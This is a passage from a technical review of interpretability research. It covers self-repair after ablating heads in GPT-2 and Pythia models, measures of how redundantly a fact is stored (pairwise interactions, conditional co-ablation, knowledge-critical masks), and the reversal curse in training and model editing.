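Anti-erasure can only restore what a later component was removing, whereas a backup head can add support of its own. In the task with Mary and John, Rushing and Nanda gave the later backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads read, and the backups began copying the name. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that what the earlier heads do with it normally keeps the later ones from copying much.

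Release after an ablation shows that another component was opposing the answer, but it doesn't reveal a second source for the answer. A backup may be a second source, or it may only be another way of reading the same stored information, like the near-duplicate country heads in Pythia.

### Why training might produce self-repair

A model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so parameters that protect against such a loss seem wasted. Dropout could explain why some models have them, but the Hydra experiment showed that self-repair can arise without dropout.

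McGrath and colleagues suggest that training without dropout might have a similar effect. If weight updates occasionally broke a component, a network that could tolerate the damage would have an advantage during training, even if this tolerance had no use afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and emphasise that it is conjecture. They also mention superposition, a possible explanation suggested by others.

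Rushing and Nanda discuss an account in which self-repair needs no such advantage. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer's input represents a guess at the next token, and the layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task. The first to receive the relevant signal does it and marks the task as complete. Removing that head leaves the signal in place, so a later head can respond to it.

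Some of their experiments fit this account. They scaled up a head's output and added it back to the same head's input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the right token, and the more they added, the less it contributed. We would expect this if the head's output indicated that the task was complete. The behaviour of the backup heads in the residual-stream experiment also fits. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output. Some circuits also depend on a particular sequence of specialised heads, which doesn't look like a series of layers making similar corrections. The hypothesis may well describe some components but not the whole network.

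Self-repair could also be partly a side effect of the unnatural internal states that ablation can produce. The rescaling effect follows from how normalization works, though Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned self-repair. They warn that other apparent repairs may have similar explanations. As precautions, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed.

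### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that components which seem to compensate were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model, and that ablation only changes how much of it they receive. A deletion tests only one level of the signal, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that responds in proportion to the signal.

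To vary the level, they asked models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with the same subject and relation but a different object, and they measured how far the logits for the right verdict exceeded those for the wrong one. They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

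Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The team sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a' - a)$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model. At 0, the neuron's activation is halfway between its values on the statement and its partner, so it favours neither verdict. At −1, the neuron has the activation it would have on the partner. Any replacement value corresponds to some dose. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5, which pushes it past its normal activation for the opposite verdict instead of just removing the signal. If the activations were 2 and −2, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of 0. The same ablation can therefore give a different dose on each prompt.

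The team then measured how much a later neuron, or another direction in the weights, contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They did this by replacing its value with its value on the partner statement, while holding the core at the corresponding dose in both runs. The drop in the right verdict's lead is the contribution $E$, which they fitted with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

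The intercept is the component's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and the slope $\gamma$ measures its response to the core. For one late neuron in the Gemma model, the fit for true statements is roughly $E = -0.33 - 0.73\lambda$. The neuron lowers the right verdict's lead by 1.06 in the intact model and by only 0.33 at dose 0, and raises it by 0.40 at dose −1. An experimenter who compared only the intact model with the deletion might conclude that the neuron had begun compensating for the damage, although its effect followed the same line throughout.

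Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions across the four models, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays, because the latter pass on the core's signal. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components.

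The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is linear. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, and so did a curve with a quadratic term. Beyond dose −1 the response levelled off and the line no longer fit. The team acknowledges that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that it is linear.

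They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with the task about Mary and John, using two Name Mover Heads as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next steepest. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded and one had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they included the copy-suppression head in the core.

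### Is anything repaired?

The strongest evidence that backups are recruited comes from the same circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three Name Mover Heads and found that the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the right name's lead by 0.57 logits, so their response had preserved part of that lead. The backups still stood out when the team held the normalization fixed.

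Together, the backups supported the answer before the removal, so it is hard to explain these figures by saying that they merely stopped opposing it. But the figures are still consistent with a gradual response. Suppose a head contributes 0.6 at dose 1 and 1.1 at dose 0. Its slope is negative, so Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, even though it supports the answer throughout. Earlier work had classed five of their seven heads as backups. A negative slope shows that a component makes up for a loss of signal, but we need its contribution in the intact model to know whether it opposes the answer less or supports it more.

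The experiments also differ in how much they remove. Ahmad and colleagues left one of the three Name Movers outside the core, so they could have missed a response that begins only when all three are removed. However, Gong and colleagues found that removing more Name Movers made the backups respond more strongly, which is closer to a gradual response than to a switch.

This dispute is partly about words. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that many components respond gradually, in a way already built into the weights, and that no special repair process needs to start. Later components still preserve some of the answer, however, so the loss is partly compensated. The gradual-response account is most useful for prediction. The size of a component's slope correlated with how closely its input weights matched the direction the core writes (a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 81 directions),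 so it might be possible to predict which components will respond before deleting anything.

The True/False task involves stored facts, but it tests how a model judges a completed statement, and the counterweights in that experiment act on the words for the verdict. It is an open question whether the same pattern holds when a model has to produce "Italy" itself. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%. The two figures come from different interventions and measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other.

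### An account of the remaining loss

Gupta and colleagues avoid having to choose a single mechanism by measuring several at once. They remove heads that retrieve the right name from the prompt and track how far the logit for that name exceeds the logit for the other one. The accounting uses five quantities:

- The deficit $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the targeted heads.
- The release $R$ is the change in the contribution of the copy-suppression heads, positive when they oppose the right name less.
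- The backup response $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- The normalization term $N$ is the part of the change that these contributions don't explain when the rescaling factor keeps its original value.
- The output harm $H$ is the amount by which the right name's lead actually falls.

They are related by

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

This identity extends the earlier formula for the total effect, which left out the change in $\sigma$. It shows where the compensation comes from, but it doesn't explain why the components respond, because it holds by construction, apart from small numerical errors. $B$ covers more than its name suggests, including any anti-erasure by MLP neurons.

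In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads lowered the right name's lead by 0.41 logits before any damage. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten strongest retrieval heads, 0.32 of this opposition disappeared. The backup response added 0.51, and total repair was 0.97, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The harm was therefore

$$H = D - 0.32 - 0.51 - 0.14 = D - 0.97$$

Release soon reaches a limit because, once the suppressing heads have stopped opposing the name, they can compensate further only by starting to support it. When twenty or more heads were removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. The normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the harm once about 140 heads were removed.

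### Less repair in larger models

The Pythia models suit a comparison across sizes because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads does more damage in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues estimated how much each model would repair after a 0.5-logit deficit. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, which left the right name's lead about 0.05 above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained unrepaired.

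Most of the difference between the models at this deficit comes from copy suppression. The suppressing heads had been lowering the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model had much more suppression to release. After the release, about 27% of the deficit remained in the 410M model and nearly 90% in the 12B model.

A second experiment, on 2,000 new prompts, used deficits of about 0.8 logits and covered all six sizes. In the following table, all values except the percentages are in logits.

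| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Backup response | Normalization | Harm | Harm as share of deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

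The three smaller models repaired the whole deficit or slightly more, while the three larger ones left more than half of it unrepaired. Repair seems to drop abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B parameters rather than decline steadily. Release accounts for most of the repair at 410M but almost none at 1B and 1.4B, where the backup response accounts for nearly all of it. With only one trained model at each size, we can't tell how much of this pattern is due to size and how much to chance differences between training runs.

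Backup heads still matter in the larger models. In the 12B model, the net response of the remaining attention heads restored only 0.07 logits, but preventing selected backup heads from changing increased the harm by 0.30. The net response may be small because many heads respond at once and partly cancel one another. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response, whereas the 12B model needed 34 heads to reach that share. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested whether cancellation explains the small net response.

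They also hypothesize that smaller models overshoot the right answer and rely on copy suppression to correct it, while larger models form the answer more accurately from the start. That would resemble the error correction in iterative inference. When they converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, the right name's lead over the other name in the four smaller models rose above its final value and then fell. But this overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead, and they observed the link with suppression without manipulating suppression during training.

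Other tests mostly support the trend. When the team stored the retrieval heads' weights at 4-bit precision instead of removing the heads, the share of the deficit left unrepaired rose from 55% in the 410M Pythia model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. Removing a random half of the eligible attention heads produced no consistent trend.

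All of these scaling results concern retrieving a name from the prompt, so whether they apply to stored facts is untested. The Hydra experiment is a reason not to assume they do. Repair at that model's middle layers was about 70% on factual prompts, whereas the similarly sized 6.9B Pythia model restored only 32% of its deficit on the naming task. The models, the tasks and the parts removed all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of stored facts, but it does show that size alone is a poor guide to how much of a deleted contribution a model will restore.

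## Measuring how widely a fact is spread

The evidence so far comes in several units, such as layers on a path, heads in a circuit and logits that return after an ablation. A single number for how distributed or redundant a fact is would make facts and models easier to compare. It would also help anyone deleting a fact estimate how much of the model they need to change. There are several candidate measures, but they give different results even for a network with two components.

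### Counting components and sets

One could count the components whose removal weakens the answer, find the smallest set whose removal destroys recall, or count the separate sets that are each enough for recall. The table shows these measures for the earlier example, in which the logit for "Italy" is 10 when A and B both work and 0 when neither does. Recall counts as complete at 10 and destroyed at 0.

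| | Both needed | Additive: A gives 6, B gives 4 | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components whose removal lowers the logit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest set whose removal destroys recall | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of separate sufficient sets | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Counting the components that have an effect gives 0 for the redundant fact, the same as for two components unrelated to it. The count can also include components that influence an answer without storing it, as Balogh found for the supposed "knowledge neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

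The number of sufficient sets comes closest to the usual meaning of redundancy. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate groups of "degenerate knowledge neurons" for the same fact, and *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) defines them formally. Any one group is enough for the model to express the fact, and suppressing all of them makes the model lose it. But sufficient sets can overlap, as the paths that Hochman and colleagues found may do, and removing a shared layer then breaks every set that includes it. The smallest breaking set accounts for this overlap because it must include at least one component from every sufficient set, so it is the best of the three measures for predicting how hard a fact is to delete.

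The smallest set is also the hardest to find. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 487,344 sets of three and more than 10⁴³ sets in all. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that a similar search in general neural circuits belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects an efficient method. Their proof relies on circuits that are themselves that hard to simulate. A single run of a transformer is easier to simulate, so the result doesn't directly apply to transformers. In practice, researchers use greedy searches. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that these can stop at a circuit from which no single component can be removed, even though several could be removed together. The size of a set found this way is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

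The gap between direct and total effect takes much less compute to measure. For the three Name Mover Heads in the task with Mary and John, Gong and colleagues found a joint direct effect of 2.52 logits but a total effect of only 0.28 when the heads were removed. A large gap like this reveals compensation, but a gap of zero doesn't rule out redundancy. If two redundant components both act through a later one, neither has a direct effect and removing either one alone changes nothing, so both have a gap of zero. The gap also combines two opposite responses. If later components contribute 3 logits less because they depended on the removed component, and 3 more because they compensate for it, the two changes cancel.

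### Interaction between removals

A measure that separates the three arrangements needs to compare removing two components together with removing each alone. Let $L$ be the loss of logit as a share of the loss when both are gone. The pairwise interaction is the joint loss minus the two single losses:

$$I(A,B) = L(AB) - L(A) - L(B)$$

| | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
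|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The interaction is also the amount by which B's effect grows once A is removed. Its value depends on whether the loss is measured in logits or probabilities. In the additive case, if "France" is the only rival and its logit stays at 3, the probability of "Italy" is 99.9% in the intact model, 73.1% without A, 95.3% without B and 4.7% without both. The interaction in probabilities is +0.64, so the fact looks largely redundant even though the effects of A and B on its logit are additive.

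Authors also use the words differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which shows that patching several components at once mixes their separate effects with interactions between them, uses the same sign convention as the formula above. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a model of cells rather than language, and uses "redundancy" for joint damage that is smaller than the sum of the single losses, which is a negative interaction under the formula above. When recall needs both A and B, removing B adds no damage once A is gone, so the usage makes some sense, but the model has no spare route to the fact.

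Pairs aren't always enough. The third-order interaction is the part of the joint loss that remains after subtracting all the single effects and pairwise interactions:

$$I(A,B,C) = L(ABC) - L(AB) - L(AC) - L(BC) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C)$$

If any one of three components suffices, removing one or two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is 0 and only the third-order interaction, which is +1, shows the redundancy. But if all three components are needed, the third-order interaction is also +1, because 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. The sign therefore has a clear meaning only for pairs, and interpreting a higher-order interaction requires looking at the lower orders too.

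Researchers can also classify components by comparing noising with denoising, since noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats additive contributions as a third type, the ADDER gate, and proves that both methods find every part of an ADDER gate. A component that both methods find is therefore likely to be additive. The paper also shows that the smallest circuit reproducing a model's behaviour needs only one branch of each OR gate, so a search for small circuits will tend to leave out redundant branches.

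*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses interaction to check whether a circuit is missing redundant parts. If removing a component does more damage in the circuit alone than in the full model, something outside the circuit can probably replace it. The paper found preliminary evidence of missing redundant parts in one of its case studies but no such evidence in another.

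### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of heads is impractical, but we can ask which components begin to matter once a particular set has gone. In the conditional co-ablation method of Gong and colleagues, the experimenter supplies a primary set $S$ and removes every other component $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost $S$. Write $z$ for the logits, with a subscript for what is missing. The score is

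$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A component that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores high because its effect grows.

Gong and colleagues prove that intact-model measurements of each component can miss a backup completely. In their constructed example, $q$ is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it has gone. The backup has activation $a = 1$, which becomes 0 if someone removes it. Together they add this to the logits:

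$$\big[q + (1-q)\,a\big]\,w$$

The vector $w$ holds the logits that make up the answer. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 for any $a$. Removing the backup or nudging its activation therefore has no effect, so gradient-based scores are also zero. A component with the same activation but no connection to the output gives the same measurements. When $q$ falls to 0, the bracket becomes $a$, and the backup supplies the whole answer.

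They also prove that the signed change in a component's effect is the sum of every interaction that links the component to members of $S$. The method gets this sum without calculating each interaction separately. With three primary heads and 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small, it took 283 evaluations, while measuring the pairwise interactions alone would have taken 567.

In the test on GPT-2 Small, removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads to see whether the eight known backups ranked near the top. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random ranking would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution score from the intact model and 0.603 for single ablation. Measuring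 effects only in the damaged model gave 0.758, so comparing the damaged and intact models accounts for more than half of the improvement over single ablation.

The ranking is a little less clean than these figures suggest. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top twenty. The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence from the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the Name Movers reached 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name reached 0.96, though one has to know what the heads do to think of that measure.

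Removing both groups of heads did much more damage than the single losses suggested:

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

With the two groups as A and B, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits, or 0.55 of the joint loss, which is about halfway between additive and fully redundant. Even together, the eleven heads are not a breaking set, because removing them left about half of the original lead and the model still preferred the right name on 71% of the prompts.

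Removing any three important heads might have made the same eight heads look like backups. To check this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the Name Movers in depth, the damage caused by removing them, and the size of the output change. Using these sets as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the real primary set lowered its ROC-AUC to 0.74.

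The test is somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct effects in the intact model. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of primary set and three prompt templates, the score correlated positively with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The main test also involves copying a name rather than recalling a stored fact. The method needs a primary set as input, so to use it on the Colosseum, an experimenter would first have to find a set of components that carries "Italy".

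### Learned masks

Instead of removing components one by one, researchers can train an optimizer to choose which weights to remove. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 models and small groups of related facts, such as "A chart is a map". They gave each weight $\theta_i$ a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 if the weight belongs to the subnetwork they want to remove. The model that remains has the weights

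$$(1 - m_i)\,\theta_i$$

Training changes only the mask, not the original weights. An optimizer can't gradually adjust mask values that must be 0 or 1, so the team gave each weight a continuous score. They rounded the score to 0 or 1 when running the model, but computed gradients as if it were unrounded. The training objective makes the remaining model as uncertain as possible about the target facts, while keeping its predictions on other facts and ordinary text close to the original model's. It also penalises large masks. The team calls the removed part a knowledge-critical subnetwork.

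The table gives the rise in perplexity for GPT-2 Small in tests with seven groups of 11 to 19 facts. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 100 tokens. The original values were about 162 for the target facts, 73 for other facts and 38 for ordinary text.

| What was removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
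| Weights chosen by training | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by training | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Masks over weights removed the target facts with almost no damage elsewhere. Masks over whole neurons were less precise, possibly because each neuron is used for many facts. The percentages refer only to the upper half of the layers, the only ones masked. In GPT-2 Small, those layers hold about 42 million weights, so 1.4% is roughly 600,000 weights for about 14 facts. That is far more than the facts should need at the capacities measured earlier, so the size of a mask is a poor measure of how much space a fact takes up.

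### Breaking an answer without storing it

An optimizer that can change any of 42 million weights may find some that don't store an answer but break it when changed. It could disable a head that carries the answer, or weaken a connection that normally cancels crosstalk. Successful edits are weak evidence of storage for a similar reason. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model for the desired behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that ROME scored above 96% on its own editing objective at layers of GPT-J other than the last, so success at one layer does little to distinguish it from the others.

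The position of a mask seems to depend little on which facts it removes. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts with three random seeds, the resulting subnetworks shared only about 3.7% of their combined weights. Subnetworks for three different groups of facts shared almost as much, about 3.6%. Removing all three subnetworks for the same facts raised the target perplexity about five times as much as removing one, while removing only the weights they had in common did almost nothing. The facts probably depend on many weights, and an optimizer can disrupt them in many places. If the model instead held three copies, removing one would leave the other two available, but each mask suppressed the facts by itself.

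Specificity tests check whether a mask causes general damage. They include the comparisons with other facts, ordinary text and random masks. The suppression also held for 20 other phrasings. In another test, the team removed the knowledge behind a set of common-sense questions and then fine-tuned the model to answer such questions. Accuracy on the affected questions was 3.6 to 14.4 percentage points lower than for the full model, depending on the fine-tuning method. With random masks, it ranged from 3.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher. If the masks had only disturbed how the model expresses its answers, fine-tuning should have repaired more of the loss. However, the control facts shared no subjects or objects with the target facts, so the comparison with other facts could miss damage to facts about the same things.

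A sufficiency test removes the rest of the masked layers' weights and measures whether the subnetwork can still express the facts. Weights that only disrupt an answer should fail this test. When Bayazit and colleagues added this requirement to the objective, the subnetworks grew from 1.4% to 4.3% of the weights. Training for expression alone produced subnetworks of 0.2%, but removing them also damaged other facts. They warn that such a subnetwork may compute the right answer in isolation without being responsible for it in the full model.

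A convincing candidate should therefore pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove that it stores the fact. The lower layers remained intact throughout, and earlier experiments suggest that much of the information about a subject enters there. A subnetwork in the upper layers could pass both tests by using a fact that the lower layers supply. A more direct test would be to copy the candidate's weights into a model that lacks the fact, as weight patching does for instruction following.

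Another approach is to train a fact into known weights and test whether a localisation method finds it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small set of weights to memorise chosen text. In a companion test on naturally memorised text, removing fewer than 0.5% of neurons, selected by a learned mask, lowered memorisation accuracy by 60%. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), removing such neurons often affected other memorised text. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the idea to unlearning by training personal information about invented or selected profiles into specified weights. These tests can expose a bad localisation method, but facts that researchers have confined to chosen weights may be easier to find than facts from ordinary training.

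### The unit and the ablation change the result

The same facts can look fairly concentrated at one level of the model and scattered at another. Suppose two heads in the same layer are each enough to produce "Italy". Removing single heads gives an interaction of +1, but removing whole layers shows one necessary layer and no redundancy. If each head needs all its weights, two weights from the same head have an interaction of 0, while one from each head gives +1. A count is also hard to interpret without its unit, since GPT-2 Small can be divided into 12 layers, 144 attention heads or 36,864 MLP neurons. In experiments by Bayazit and colleagues, neuron masks for the same facts overlapped by 34% to 44% across seeds, compared with 3% to 4% for weight masks.

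Ahmad and colleagues showed that zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of a signal, so the kind of ablation matters. Conditional co-ablation performed well under four kinds of replacement, with ROC-AUCs between 0.941 and 0.974, while those for single ablation ranged from 0.603 to 0.753. The size of the effect is less stable than the ranking. When Gong and colleagues halved the Name Movers' output instead of removing it, the average effect of ablating a backup grew about half as much. A measured interaction may therefore be larger or smaller when a different amount of the signal is removed.

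Patching and weight ablation also test different things. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that patching alters a single run, while ablating weights changes the parameters used in every run. Even if patching a set of heads breaks recall on one Colosseum prompt, zeroing those heads' weights may not break it on a rephrased prompt.

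## One fact stored separately for each direction and question format

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A person who knows the first fact also knows the second, but a model may have to learn the two separately. It may even use different weights to answer open and multiple-choice questions about the same fact.

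### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes models that learn "A is B" in training but can't produce A when the prompt contains only B. To control what the model had seen, the team invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. Thirty facts gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and 30 others gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, all with the name and description in the same order.

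| Order in training | Accuracy on questions in that order | Accuracy on reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the name-first facts, the team also tested whether the description made the right name any more probable than a random one. They found no detectable difference in 12 training runs with models of four sizes. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help either. Models could easily reverse "A is B" when the sentence was in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores.

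The evidence for real facts is less direct. GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted one right answer as a success. They didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, but they suspect that it put the parent first less often. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because so many facts are rare. They propose training on every text a second time in reverse, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

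### Why training stores one direction

Next-token training explains much of this. For the sentence "A is B", treating A and B as single tokens, the model minimises

$$-\log p(A) - \log p(\text{is} \mid A) - \log p(B \mid A \text{ is})$$

The last term rewards the model for predicting B from A, but no term rewards the reverse. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training therefore adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but need not add information about A to its representation of B. They offer this as a sketch and leave a full explanation to future work.

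The linear memory described earlier makes the asymmetry concrete. Suppose training on this sentence adds the outer product $v_B k_A^\top$ to a weight matrix. For a question that starts from B, the new term returns

$$(v_B k_A^\top)\,k_B = (k_A \cdot k_B)\,v_B$$

If the keys of A and B don't overlap, this is zero. If they do, the memory returns some of B again, which doesn't help the model find A. In one sense the information is there, since multiplying $v_B$ by the transposed matrix would return a multiple of $k_A$. But an MLP layer doesn't multiply by the transposed matrix. To recall A from B, the model needs another entry, with B's key and A as the value.

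### Edits that stop at one direction

ROME changes the value that one layer returns for a subject's key, so the same reasoning predicts that its edits won't work in reverse. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* with a benchmark called BAKE. One of its edits makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. The edited model should then answer the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?", with "Paris" instead of "London". A second version of the question asks whether the capital of England is Paris.

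The table gives the percentage of correct answers after edits to LLaMA-3 8B. AlphaEdit is a newer method from the same family as ROME and MEMIT. IKE puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt without changing any weights.

| Method | Edited prompt | Reverse question | Reverse yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
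| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

The editing methods almost never changed the answer to the reverse question. They also left the probability of the old answer nearly unchanged, so the edits were not close to succeeding. The yes/no scores are higher, but "yes" is always the correct answer, so an edit that made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general would also raise them.

In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, ROME made the model complete "Geoffrey Chaucer is the author of" with the title of a Sherlock Holmes story. When asked who wrote that story, the model still named Conan Doyle, which depends on a fact about him that the edit didn't change. BAKE's reverse questions therefore test whether the new fact is available in reverse, not whether the old one survived. To test survival after the edit to Paris, we would ask the model for the capital of France. The edit changes what the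 layer returns for "Paris", but this question starts from "France", so we should expect the model to still answer "Paris".

### Answers in both directions without a shared representation

Other kinds of training can produce correct answers in both directions. In masked language modelling, the model learns to restore hidden words from the words on both sides. Models that generate text left to right can learn similarly if each training example shows a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined whether such training leads a model to store a fact as a single unit.

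Most facts in the training data appeared in both orders, which taught the models that the relations are reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward order. Standard next-token training produced almost no correct reverse answers. Masked language modelling reached 100% accuracy on a synthetic dataset and 86.4% on invented celebrities, while the method for left-to-right models reached 99.5% and 45.0% on the same datasets. But when training never hid the first entity of a fact, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods. Restoring A in "[hidden] is B" is nearly the same task as answering the reverse question, so the masked models had already practised the reverse direction on the test facts.

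The team then compared the models' internal states just before they produced the missing entity. If a model stored both directions as one unit, its state for "A is …" should be closer to its state for the reversed question than to its state for an unrelated fact. In both kinds of model, the states for the two directions remained far apart. Linear classifiers also found no consistent shift from the state for a fact to the state for its reverse. In the left-to-right model, that shift looked no different from the shift to an unrelated fact, and in the masked model it looked like the shift to another fact about the same entity.

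Correct answers in both directions therefore don't prove shared storage, but these results don't prove separate storage either. Some distance between the two states is inevitable, because one has to produce B and the other A. Two questions could also use the same weights and still lead to distant states. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that their classifiers can't rule out a non-linear link between the two directions.

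### A structure that carries edits across

A better test of shared storage is to change a fact in one direction and see whether it also changes in the other. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found models in which this happens, in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families, such as who is whose husband, son or sister. For half the families, they left out every fact about who is whose father or mother, and later tested the models on the missing facts.

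The result depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. With little weight decay, all the models memorised the training facts but did poorly on the missing ones. With more, some models got almost all the missing facts right, while others with the same setting still failed. Reversal may not explain all of this success, since a model can also infer a child's father from the mother's husband.

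In a model that succeeded, the middle layers had what the team calls a bilinear structure. Each relation $r$ corresponds to a matrix $M_r$, and the score for subject $s$ and object $o$ is

$$s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s$$

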